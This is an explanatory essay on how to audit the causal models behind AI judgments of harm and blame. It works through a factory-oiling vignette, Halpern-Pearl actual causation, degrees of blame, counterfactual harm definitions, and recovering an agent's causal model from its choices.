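# Auditing the Causal Assumptions Behind AI Judgments

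## What is a causal assumption, and what would auditing one involve?

A causal assumption is a claim about cause and effect that a judgment depends on but the available evidence does not settle. Doctors, courts and accident investigators make such assumptions, and so do AI systems whenever they label an act harmful or name someone as responsible. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, requires Claude to weigh the counterfactual impact of an action (what difference it makes, given what would have happened anyway) and whether Claude would be the proximate cause of a harm. Judging either requires some picture of how causes lead to effects. No programmer wrote that picture into a trained neural network, so if the network has one, it lies somewhere in a very large number of numerical weights. Auditing that picture means finding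 out what it is, whether the system's judgments depend on it, and whether it is right.

### One breakdown, two causal models

Researchers on causal judgment use several versions of a story that shows how much a simple answer can take for granted. Janet works in maintenance at a factory, and oiling the machines is her job. Kate works in human resources and knows how to oil the machines, but it is not her responsibility. One day Janet forgets to oil one of them. Kate does not oil it either, and a few days later it breaks down. Would it have kept running if Kate had oiled it?

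It is easy to answer yes without noticing that the answer needs a fact missing from the story, namely how much oiling the machine requires. A structural causal model makes the gap visible. Such a model is a set of variables with an equation for each, and the equation says how the variable's direct causes, together with chance, fix its value. Here let J be 1 if Janet oils the machine and 0 if she does not, let K do the same for Kate, and let B be 1 if the machine breaks. Two background quantities, U_J and U_K, stand for whatever outside the model decides whether each woman oils that day (memory, a free moment). Both versions of the model begin with the same two equations:

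J ← U_J  
K ← U_K

They differ in the third:

(a) B ← (1 − J)(1 − K)  
(b) B ← 1 − J·K

In version (a), the machine breaks only if neither person oils it, while in version (b) it breaks if either person doesn't oil it.

| Who oils the machine | Version (a) | Version (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (what happened) | breaks | breaks |
| Kate only | runs | breaks |
| Janet only | runs | breaks |
| Both | runs | runs |

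Both versions match everything that happened. To see whether Kate made a difference, we have to intervene, which means setting a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. This intervention is written do(K = 1). We replace Kate's equation with K = 1, leave the other equations alone and recalculate B. Version (a) gives (1 − 0)(1 − 1) = 0, so the machine runs, while version (b) gives 1 − 0·1 = 1, so it still breaks.

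Researchers fill this gap without saying so. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of the story in a benchmark of 1,093 annotated cases. The annotation marks each woman's omission as necessary for the breakdown and neither as sufficient, which is version (a). Nothing in the benchmark's text of the story rules out version (b), so the annotators supplied the equation themselves. Their choice was sensible, since a firm that gives the job to one person presumably owns a machine that one person can keep running.

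A bare verdict also doesn't show which equation somebody has in mind. *Causal Stories*, an online collection of vignettes (short, controlled stories written to elicit a judgment), gives 25 people's answers to each question. In one variant, only 40% said that Janet's failure to oil the machine caused it to break. In another, 24% said that it broke because of Kate. The 60% who answered "no" about Janet may have pictured version (b), in which her oil alone would not have saved the machine. Or they may have pictured version (a) and withheld the word "cause" because Janet, in that variant, did not notice her lapse.

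People often draw a causal model as a causal graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The factory's graph is J → B ← K in both versions. A graph shows which variables enter each equation but not the equation's form, so an auditor who recovered only the arrows in an AI system's picture of the factory still could not predict its answer about Kate. Absent arrows matter too, and the lack of one between J and K rules out that Kate's decision depends on Janet's. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, Kate notices that Janet has not oiled the machine, so an arrow J → K arguably belongs in the graph. With that arrow, answering "what if Janet had oiled it?" also requires asking what Kate would have done in response.

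### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels, which correspond roughly to seeing, doing and imagining. The first level, association, covers questions such as how often the machine breaks on days when Kate has not oiled it, or P(B = 1 | K = 0), which good records are enough to answer. The second, intervention, covers questions such as how often it would break if the management made Kate oil it every day, or P(B = 1 | do(K = 1)). The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened in a particular case whose outcome is already known. For example, given that neither woman oiled the machine and it broke, would it have run had Kate oiled it? To answer, we infer that day's background conditions from the facts, change K, and run the equations again under the same conditions. Questions of blame are usually counterfactual.

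Data from one level do not in general answer questions at the next. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, show the gap between seeing and doing with an invented drug. Doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with high blood pressure, and in this example only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not, so anyone relying on the records would recommend it. Yet 25% would survive if everyone were made to take it, and 40% would if everyone were kept from taking it. The drug kills patients who lack the resistance. This doesn't show in the records because those patients seldom take the drug.

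A randomised trial would reveal the drug's real effect, but trials can't settle every causal question. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which half of treated patients recover, and so do half of untreated patients. In one model, the treatment does nothing, and a coin flip decides in advance who recovers. In another, half the patients recover only if treated, and the other half only if left untreated. Both models predict the same results for every observation and experiment. But if a patient had the treatment and died, the first model implies that the patient would have died anyway, while the second implies that the patient would have lived without it. As Bareinboim and colleagues point out, who or what is to blame for the death depends on which model is true.

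They also prove that such cases are typical. By their Causal Hierarchy Theorem, the three levels stay distinct for almost every structural causal model, meaning that a model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions do exist. The choice between (a) and (b) is easy because J and K fully determine the outcome in both, so a single trial in which Kate oils and Janet doesn't would decide it.

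Causal inference is still possible, but it requires a causal assumption in addition to lower-level data, such as a missing arrow in a causal diagram or the form of an equation. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe their subject as the science of the consequences of interventions, which needs assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. An AI system that answers the question about Kate has relied on some causal assumption, whether or not anyone can say what it is.

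### Two senses of "world model"

The part of an AI system that would hold such assumptions is usually called its world model, a term that "remains loosely defined", according to Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). The term has two common uses, and *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024), a survey by Jingtao Ding and colleagues, is organised around them.

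The term "world model" sometimes means a representation of how things currently stand. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. In between, the network may represent the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. They say a network contains a world model if some simple function of its internal activations, typically a linear one, returns that simplified state. To keep the definition from being trivial, they also require that no equally simple function of the raw input returns it. The sentence "Kate did not put oil in the machine", for example, is already in the prompt, so finding that fact again inside the network may show very little. They deliberately leave out what happens when the robot acts.

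In the other use, a world model predicts what follows from the present state and an action. A system can succeed in one sense without succeeding in the other. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, note that a video generator can produce very realistic futures and still lose track of hidden state or causal structure, while a system with a good compact representation of the state may render the future poorly. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) treats the two as successive stages, encoding and then extrapolation. A system that encodes two different colours identically has already made an error at the encoding stage.

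In the factory, the current state is J = 0, K = 0 in both version (a) and version (b). The versions differ only in what oil would do. So even if a network represented the current state perfectly, that representation would not be enough to answer the question about Kate.

A predictor need not be causal either. Suppose Kate oils the machine only when she hears it grinding. The records will then show breakdowns following her visits, and a system trained on them will predict trouble after K = 1. That works as a forecast but gets the effect of oil backwards. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) sets out when a prediction that takes an action as input counts as the effect of an intervention rather than only a forecast. Either the actions must be randomised, or nothing unmeasured may influence both the action and the outcome once the state is known. Two more technical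 conditions must hold in either case.

Nobody can point to the component of a trained network that is its world model, so the most useful sense of the term for these systems is a broad one that covers both uses. In this sense, a world model is whatever in a system lets it predict how its environment behaves and responds to actions.

### The factory and the network

Suppose a language model reads the story and answers that Kate is partly to blame. There are now two causal models to think about, and it is easy to run them together. One is about the factory, with J, K and B as its variables. The other is about the network, and its variables are the words of the prompt, the activations at each layer and the answer at the end. Setting K = 1 in the factory means that Kate picks up an oil can. Intervening on the network means that a researcher overwrites some activations while it runs. (Researchers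 can do that as often as they like, which is more than anyone can do with an accident that has already happened.)

A network can hold an accurate model of the factory and not use it. Li and colleagues describe how this is logically possible. The activations could fall into two parts, with a world model in one and the rest of the computation reading only the other. The network might then base its verdict on Kate on the words "human resources" and not on its representation of the machine's state. As an example of a representation that does affect the output, they cite an earlier network, trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

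Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that Pearl's levels apply to the network as much as to the factory. Take a language model's refusals of harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, that is an association. It shows that refusal can be read off that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal on the prompts tested. Whether some change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered is a counterfactual question, which requires still more evidence. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of networks and found that about half can be read as claiming more than the evidence supports.

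An auditor needs both models and a way to match them. The main formal proposal for this is causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on a simple causal model and on the corresponding parts of a network have matching effects.

### What an audit has to deliver

For the verdict on Kate, an audit would have to name the variables and arrows that the system assumes, along with the equation for B, because the question depends on it. It would also have to test whether the verdict depends on these assumptions. One way is to add a sentence to the story saying that the machine has two oil points and needs both filled, then see whether the verdict changes as the supposed model predicts. Without such a test, the auditor may have found a causal model that doesn't affect the judgment. Finally, the audit would have to compare the assumed model with the facts. This is easy in a vignette, where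 the author can stipulate the equation, but it can be the hardest part in a real accident, because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise.

The evidence for an audit comes from three sources: behaviour, stated reasons and internal activations. Behaviour is the pattern of a system's answers or actions across varied cases. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that, for one class of decision tasks, an agent that does well under a wide enough range of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model, which can be recovered from its choices. Stated reasons are what a system writes when asked to explain an answer. They are easy to collect but may have played no part in producing the answer. Internal activations are the numbers a network computes while producing its answer, and researchers can read and overwrite them.

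An audit can also find that a set of judgments is incoherent or that some of them are incorrect. The judgments are coherent if one can derive them all from one causal model under one stated definition of harm or responsibility. Whether they are correct also depends on whether that model matches the world. Suppose a system uses version (b) to judge a machine that works as in version (a). It will answer that Kate's oil alone would not have helped, that Janet's alone would not have either, and that both together would have. These answers are coherent, but the first two are false. If blame requires that the person could have made a difference alone, this error will also lead the system to clear both women.

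Incoherence can be hard to detect. Given that the machine broke when nobody oiled it, eight equations for B remain possible, because each of the other three rows of the table could show the machine breaking or running. Every pattern of answers to the three corresponding what-if questions matches exactly one of these equations, so no set of answers to those questions can be incoherent as long as neither woman's action affects the other's. To find a contradiction, an auditor has to ask questions that overlap. One way is to ask the same what-if question in different words. Another is to ask both whether Kate's omission caused the breakdown and whether the machine would have run had she oiled it, provided that a stated definition of "cause" connects the two answers.

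## Which causal facts do judgments of harm and responsibility depend on?

Whether Kate's failure to oil the machine caused the breakdown depends partly on what "caused" means. Under the standard legal test, called the but-for test, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Both women's omissions pass this test in version (a), where one person's oil is enough. Neither omission passes in version (b), where the machine needs oil from both women, even though the machine broke because neither of them oiled it.

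### Actual causes

The test has similar trouble with what philosophers call preemption, where one cause produces an outcome that a backup would otherwise have produced. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a stock example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the test, although we want to call it the cause.

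Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that repeats the but-for test with some other facts held in place. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. It is a definition of actual cause, meaning an event that brought about an outcome in one particular case (David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer) and not a general tendency (smoking causes cancer). Let X be one variable or several. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

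- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2.** With some set W of other variables fixed at suitable values, changing X to some other value x′ would have prevented the outcome.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it would do. Without this condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together be a cause of a forest fire.

The three definitions differ in what AC2 lets us do to W. Under the 2015 definition, we may only freeze variables at their actual values. In the bottle example, we add a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle, which is 0 because the bottle had already shattered. If we freeze this variable at 0 and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because no choice of frozen variables makes the outcome depend on it.

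The 2001 definition also lets us give W values that it never had, for instance by supposing that Billy didn't throw. To limit this freedom, it adds a sufficiency requirement. With X at its real value and W at its imagined one, the outcome must still occur, even if we put any of the remaining variables back to their real values. This rules out Billy's throw but turned out to be too weak. Suppose an accomplice loads a marksman's gun, the marksman never fires, and another gunman kills the prisoner. If we imagine the marksman firing and the gunman holding back, the death depends on the loading, which therefore becomes a cause of a death by a different gun. The 2005 revision blocks this by requiring that the outcome also occur when we change only some of the variables in W. (If the gunman holds back and nothing else changes, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives.)

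In version (a) of the factory story, each omission passes the but-for test, so all the definitions count it as a cause. They disagree about version (b). Under the 2001 definition, we may suppose that Kate did oil the machine. With K = 1, the equation B ← 1 − J·K becomes B ← 1 − J, so the breakdown depends on Janet and her omission is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is Kate's. The 2015 definition doesn't allow this supposition, because Kate did not in fact oil the machine. With K held at 0, the machine breaks whatever Janet does. Changing both J and K would have prevented the breakdown, but changing only one would not, so the cause is the pair of omissions and each omission alone is only part of a cause. Under this definition, a system is therefore correct about version (b) if it denies that Janet caused the breakdown, denies that Kate did and affirms that the two of them did, even though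 these answers may seem inconsistent.

Legal scholars have their own remedy, Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Either omission was sufficient in version (b), so both count as causes under this test. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the test with the structural definition.

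Judgments about causes depend on the choice of variables as well as the equations. Suppose the machine in version (b) has two bearings and each woman would have oiled one. We can describe the breakdown in more detail by adding three variables, for failure through Janet's bearing alone, through Kate's alone, and through both together. The first two are actually 0, so the 2015 definition lets us hold them at 0. If Janet had oiled her bearing with those two held fixed, the third would also be 0 and the machine would run, so her omission is a cause by itself. Halpern adds variables in the same way for a forest fire that had two sufficient sources. He considers the result a feature, because anyone who includes the mechanism in a model presumably cares about it. It complicates an audit, though, because two systems could agree on every what-if question about J, K and B and still differ on what caused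 the breakdown, without either having made a mistake.

These definitions also matter for automated decisions. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is rejected. The bank would also have rejected a man with her score, or Alice with a better score, so neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. But if we hold fixed the fact that Alice never failed a credit check and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is the actual cause.

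Urbaniak and colleagues also explain why such definitions are hard to apply beyond small examples. The verdict is only yes or no, the models are mostly deterministic, and checking AC2 can mean searching through exponentially many choices of W. Their alternative averages over those choices, which gives a graded score that an analyst can estimate by sampling. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. However, sampling may miss a dependence that appears under only a few choices of W.

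### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Under the 2001 definition, each person who voted for the winner of an election is a cause of the victory, whether the vote was 11–0 or 6–5. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, distinguish the two cases with a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. An act that is not a cause has degree 0. In the 6–5 vote, any of the winner's voters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch first, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6.

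In version (a) of the factory story, either woman's omission makes the difference without any other change, but in version (b) it would do so only if the other woman oiled the machine.

| | Version (a): one person's oil is enough | Version (b): the machine needs both |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | each omission is a cause | neither is |
| 2001 definition | each is a cause | each is a cause |
| 2015 definition | each is a cause | only the pair is |
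| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |

Janet and Kate are each fully responsible in version (a), since degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total.

Responsibility in this sense takes no account of what anybody knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, over all the situations that the agent considered possible before acting:

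blame = Σ Pr(situation) × responsibility in that situation

The agent may be unsure of the facts, of how the world works, or of both. Suppose Kate knows that only one person needs to oil the machine and thinks it 90% likely that Janet has already oiled it. Her blame for leaving the machine alone is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If she has noticed that Janet forgot, her blame is 1. If she has noticed but thinks versions (a) and (b) are equally likely, her blame is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75.

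An agent's degree of blame can differ greatly from their degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and nobody knows which. That marksman has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10. They also consider a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. If the doctor did not know the drug could cause them, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might reply that the doctor should have known, and the degree of blame is high when calculated from the beliefs the doctor should have had. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so somebody has to decide which set to use.

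It also leaves out intention and the alternatives open to the agent, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge. Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's later definition of degree of blameworthiness, restated in *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018), also includes how burdensome each action would have been. A separate quantity sets how much that burden matters in a given scenario. If Kate would have had to abandon an urgent meeting to oil the machine, the definition can assign her less blame for not oiling it.

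### Harm as a comparison

To say that an act did harm, we also need to know who was worse off and compared with what. On the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a number. For discrete outcomes, the harm done by action a in circumstances x with outcome y is

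h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over y*, the outcomes that might have followed from a default action ā. U is the affected person's utility, and the probability is that of y* under the default, given everything that really happened. The formula therefore measures how much worse off the person is than under the default, and the "max" stops cases in which she is better off from cancelling cases in which she is worse off. Averaging h over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it.

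In a hypothetical disease, half of untreated patients recover. Treatment A saves 30 of every 100 patients and kills none. Treatment B saves 50 but kills 20 who would have lived without treatment.

| Of every 100 patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Live with or without treatment | 50 | 30 |
| Live only because of the treatment | 30 | 50 |
| Die only because of the treatment | 0 | 20 |
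| Die with or without treatment | 20 | 0 |
| Total who recover | 80 | 80 |

If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the default is no treatment, then expected harm is 0 for A and 0.2 for B, while expected benefit is 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which equals the gain in the recovery rate (0.8 − 0.5), and Richens and colleagues prove that this identity holds generally. An agent that only maximises recoveries therefore has no reason to prefer A. To address this, they subtract the harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from the utility. With λ = 0.5, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.7.

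Recovery rates alone are not enough to determine a drug's harm. In the example that Richens and colleagues use, the more dangerous drug also has an 80% recovery rate, but it kills through an allergy unrelated to whether the patient would have survived untreated. Of every 100 patients, 20 die, and half of those would have died anyway, so the expected harm is 0.1. If all 20 would have survived untreated, the expected harm would be 0.2, but a trial would give the same recovery rates. Choosing between the two figures therefore requires a causal assumption about which patients the drug kills.

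### Compared with what?

The comparative account has trouble with omissions. Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have enjoyed. He would have been better off with them, but few people would say she harmed him. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by making "no gift" the default, so the harm is zero. If Alice were a shop clerk and Bob had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him. The equation is the same in both cases (Bob has the clubs if Alice hands them over), so the difference comes from what she owes him.

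Preemption is also a problem here. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have, he is no worse off than he would have been without Alice, yet she has surely harmed him. Richens and colleagues handle this by following only some of the causal paths from the act. They hold Eve's behaviour at what it actually was, much as the 2015 definition of cause would, and find that Alice did direct harm. But the same equations can describe both a case where Alice steals one dollar from Bob and so prevents Eve from stealing two, and a case where she shoots a captive who would otherwise have been tortured to death. They think direct harm is what matters in the theft and total harm in the shooting. Critics have a point when they say this leaves a lot to the modeller.

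Those critics, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), offer a rival definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. They replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. An act harms someone if the outcome is below that level (H1) and the act, rather than some alternative, is an actual cause of that outcome rather than a better one (H2). The harm is strict if the alternative would also not have led to a worse outcome (H3).

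They apply this definition to a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver, Bob. Doing nothing would have injured him far more. If these were the car's only options, and the default is that Bob is unhurt, then the car harmed him, but not strictly. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved to safety. If we add that option to the model and assume he would have swerved safely, the harm is strict. Under this definition, the argument between Bob and the manufacturer is about which actions were available to the car, and the definition doesn't settle it.

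In the factory example, the choice between the two kinds of default affects who harmed the owner. In version (a), Richens and colleagues' formula lets us choose a default action for each woman. Janet's is oiling the machine, which is her job, and Kate's is leaving it alone, as anyone would expect. Compared with these defaults, Janet's omission harmed the owner and Kate's did not. Beckers and colleagues' definition applies the default to the outcome, so if a broken machine is worse than the owner's default, both women harmed the owner. In version (b), the simple comparative formula gives zero harm even for Janet, because the machine would have broken anyway. On Beckers and colleagues' definition, only the two omissions together did harm.

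Richens and colleagues raise a similar objection. Suppose Alice chooses not to give Bob a golf club, and Eve robs him, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding it. A default utility high enough to make the robbery harmful makes Alice's choice harmful too. Beckers and colleagues offer a counterexample in return, in which a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare reaction far worse than the original illness. If the standard drug is the default action, the doctor counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a baseline for a particular question and doesn't imply good conduct, and that one can compare the drug with no treatment instead.

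That reply is fair, but it means that the question "how harmful is this?" has no answer until somebody chooses a baseline. In the two-treatment example, 20 of every 100 patients die on each treatment, and all of them would have lived on the other. If each treatment is the baseline for the other, both have an expected harm of 0.2, and A no longer appears safe. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people can disagree about defaults, and point out that a waiter who gets no tip has a better claim to have been harmed in the United States than in much of Europe. Two AI systems could therefore share a correct causal model and still disagree about harm.

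### What else moves people's judgments

People do not treat all but-for causes alike. In one story from the psychological literature, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy climbs on without permission, and it breaks under their combined weight. Each child is a but-for cause, as in version (a), so each has responsibility 1. But people tend to say that Billy caused the horse to break.

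In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gathered stories and findings from 24 papers on such judgments and collected 25 people's answers to each story. On average, people were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal. This figure compares groups of stories that may also differ in other ways, so it only roughly measures the effect of abnormality. An event can be abnormal because it breaks a rule or because it is statistically unusual. It also need not involve a person's behavior, since people pick out a malfunctioning machine as the cause over one that works as it should.

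The literature that Nie and colleagues review describes several other influences. People are more likely to name an agent as the cause if the agent knew that bad consequences might follow. They tend to choose someone who acted over someone who failed to act. In a sequence of events, they usually pick a later one as the cause, unless an earlier event determined the course of the rest. Intention matters to moral judgments in particular. People find an act more permissible if the harm is a side effect than if it is the means to the agent's end.

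Psychologists have tried to order these influences, and *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes three of their theories, by Bernard Weiner, Kelly Shaver, and Bertram Malle and colleagues. All three distinguish causation, responsibility and blame. Someone can be causally involved without being responsible, and mitigating circumstances can reduce blame without removing responsibility.

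In Malle's path model, published in 2014, an observer who notices that an event has violated a norm assigns blame by working through a series of questions, where each answer determines the next question. The observer first asks whether a person caused the event, because otherwise there is no one to blame. The next question is whether the person acted intentionally. If so, the observer considers the person's reasons, and a good enough reason reduces the blame. If not, the observer asks whether the person had an obligation to prevent the event and then whether the person was able to.

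Janet forgot, so her omission was unintentional. Preventing the breakdown was her job, and in version (a) she could have done it, so she is to blame. In version (b) her oil alone would not have saved the machine, which gives her a defence at the last step. An observer who thinks Kate played some causal part will find that she had no obligation, and may blame her little or not at all. The model thus uses the equation for B to determine both who was a cause and who could have prevented the outcome. It also depends on facts about duties and mental states that are not in the equations.

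### Distortions or further inputs?

Duties and intentions clearly belong in judgments of blame, but they also influence judgments about what caused what, where their place is less clear. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about why they have this influence. The psychologist Mark Alicke considers it a distortion. On his account, people react to someone's conduct as bad, want to blame that person, and exaggerate the person's causal role to justify the blame. If he is right, an AI system that has learned to answer as people do has learned a bias, and an auditor should want its causal judgments to stay the same when only the norms change.

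The opposing view is that even ordinary causal judgments require more than a causal model. In one example, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, but a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim lives. The victim survives if there is an antidote or if there is no poison, and both are true, so the equation has the same form as the one for a forest fire that either lightning or a match was enough to start. Yet most people who call the lightning a cause of the fire deny that the antidote caused the survival. Because the equations match, Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that causality must involve more than structural equations and adds a theory of what is normal.

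In a later form of this theory, which Halpern developed with Christopher Hitchcock, an imagined situation can show that something was a cause only if that situation is at least as normal as what really happened. In version (a), Janet's omission counts as a cause because we can imagine that she oils the machine and Kate doesn't, which is what happens on an ordinary day at the factory. For Kate's omission to count, we have to imagine that Janet still forgets and Kate, who works in human resources, oils the machine. That is arguably stranger than what happened, so Kate's omission doesn't count as a cause. The theory therefore gives most people's verdict without relying on any error about how the machine works.

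The effects of statistical norms and malfunctioning machines seem to support this second view, since an unusual event need not be anybody's fault. The effect of knowledge is harder for it to explain. Oiling the machine would have had the same effect, and been just as normal, whether or not Janet realised she had forgotten. If her awareness still changes how many people call her a cause, they may be letting blame affect their answer, or they may take "who caused it?" to mean "who should answer for it?"

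An auditor can separate some of these possibilities by writing two versions of the story that differ only in whose job it is to oil the machine. For each version, the auditor asks the system whether the machine would have run if Kate had oiled it, and whether Kate caused the breakdown. If only the answer about causing changes, the norm is affecting how the system selects or describes causes, and its model of the machine can be the same in both versions. If the what-if answer changes too, the norm has altered what the system assumes about how the machine works, which is a mistake on any view of ordinary causal language.

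## How much of an AI system's causal model can be worked out from its behaviour?

An auditor who wants to know whether a system assumes that Kate's oil would have saved the machine can ask it. But the system's answer may not match how it acts, so it also helps to look at its choices. Someone deciding whether to order a spare part, or whom to send to the machine, will sometimes choose differently depending on whether version (a) or version (b) is true. If an agent chooses well in enough different circumstances, its choices determine a whole causal model. The behaviour that auditors can usually observe determines much less, and reveals especially little about harm.

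### Finding where a choice switches

Richens and Everitt prove that agents which do well under a wide range of interventions must have learned a causal model. Their proof gives a procedure for extracting the model, which they illustrate with an agent that makes a single yes-or-no decision. The value of each option depends on two yes-or-no variables, X and Y, which the agent can't see. The auditor knows the agent's utility for every combination of decision, X and Y, but doesn't know how likely each combination of X and Y is, or whether X affects Y, Y affects X, or neither affects the other.

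In the factory example, let X be 1 if somebody oils the machine this morning, and let Y be 1 if it breaks down today. The agent decides whether to book a repairer for the evening, and the table uses invented numbers to show how much it gains by booking.

| | Machine breaks down | Machine runs |
|---|---|---|
| Not oiled | +4 | −1 |
| Oiled | +3 | −2 |

(Booking is worth one point more if the machine is dry, because the repairer can oil it.) The auditor can intervene on the machine and always tells the agent about it. To find the chance that a dry machine breaks down, the auditor takes five steps:

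1. Leave the machine without oil, do(X = 0), and see what the agent does. Suppose it books the repairer.
2. Use the table to find a situation in which not booking is better. One is an oiled machine that runs, where booking loses 2 points. The auditor can bring this about by fixing both variables, do(X = 1, Y = 0).
3. Mix the two interventions. With probability q, the auditor leaves the machine dry and lets the day take its course. Otherwise, the auditor fixes X = 1 and Y = 0. The agent knows q but not the result of the draw. It books at q = 1 and doesn't at q = 0, and because its expected gain from booking changes in a straight line as q rises, it switches only once.
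4. Find the switching point. If this is q = 0.4, the two options are equally good there, so 0.4G + 0.6(−2) = 0, where G is the expected gain from booking when the machine is dry. This gives G = 3.
5. Solve for the probability p that a dry machine breaks down. Booking gains 4 if it does and loses 1 if it doesn't, so 4p − (1 − p) = 3 and p = 0.8.

The agent never gave a figure for breakdowns, but it chose as if a dry machine breaks down on 80% of days. Richens and Everitt locate the switching point by drawing q at random many times and counting how often the agent picks the option it prefers at q = 0. In this example that option is declining to book, which the agent would pick in about 40% of draws.

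The auditor then repeats the procedure with an oiled machine. Suppose the result is 0.2. Since oiling changes the chance of a breakdown, there must be a causal path from X to Y. Next the auditor forces a breakdown in one case and forces the machine to run in another, and finds the chance in each case that somebody oiled it. If the two figures are the same, there is no path from Y to X. Together these figures give the graph and all its probabilities.

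In bigger problems, the auditor starts with the variables that directly affect utility and works backwards to their causes. If the auditor fixes every variable but one, that one responds only to its direct causes, which the auditor can then find one at a time. Surprisingly, the auditor learns how variables the agent never observes affect one another by watching only the agent's decision.

### What the procedure requires

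The last step relied on knowing the agent's utility. If booking gained 9 points instead of 4 when a dry machine broke down, the same switching point would give 9p − (1 − p) = 3, or p = 0.4. An agent that expects half as many breakdowns but gains more from booking when one happens would therefore switch at the same point. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that behaviour alone can't reveal both a goal and a world model without further assumptions, because many pairings of the two fit the same behaviour.

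Another condition is that the agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its utility. Booking a repairer for the evening meets this condition, as do most classification and prediction tasks, but a robot that oils the machine itself violates it. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove this restriction. They prove that agents whose actions change their environment must also have learned its causal model if they can adapt to distribution shifts, and they give an algorithm for eliciting that model.

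The requirement on the range of interventions is harder to meet. The agent has to do well under every mixture of what Richens and Everitt call local interventions, on every variable that bears on its utility. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, for instance by fixing it, flipping it or adding a constant to it. The agent must also do well when the auditor withholds some of its usual information. In a real factory, it may be impossible to force a dry machine to keep running. An auditor can describe such a situation to a language model in a prompt, but then has to assume that the model would make the same choice in a real one.

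Finally, the agent must choose well. Richens and Everitt measure how well an agent chooses by its regret, the utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. They prove that when regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it. In the factory example, booking is worth 5q − 2 points on average, so an agent with a regret of up to 0.1 might switch anywhere between q = 0.38 and q = 0.42. The auditor could then say only that p lies between about 0.75 and 0.85. With a regret of 0.5, p could be anything from 0.6 to 1. Errors of this size can hide weak causal relations, so the recovered graph may lack some arrows. Richens and Everitt also tested the procedure on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, and it recovered the causal model.

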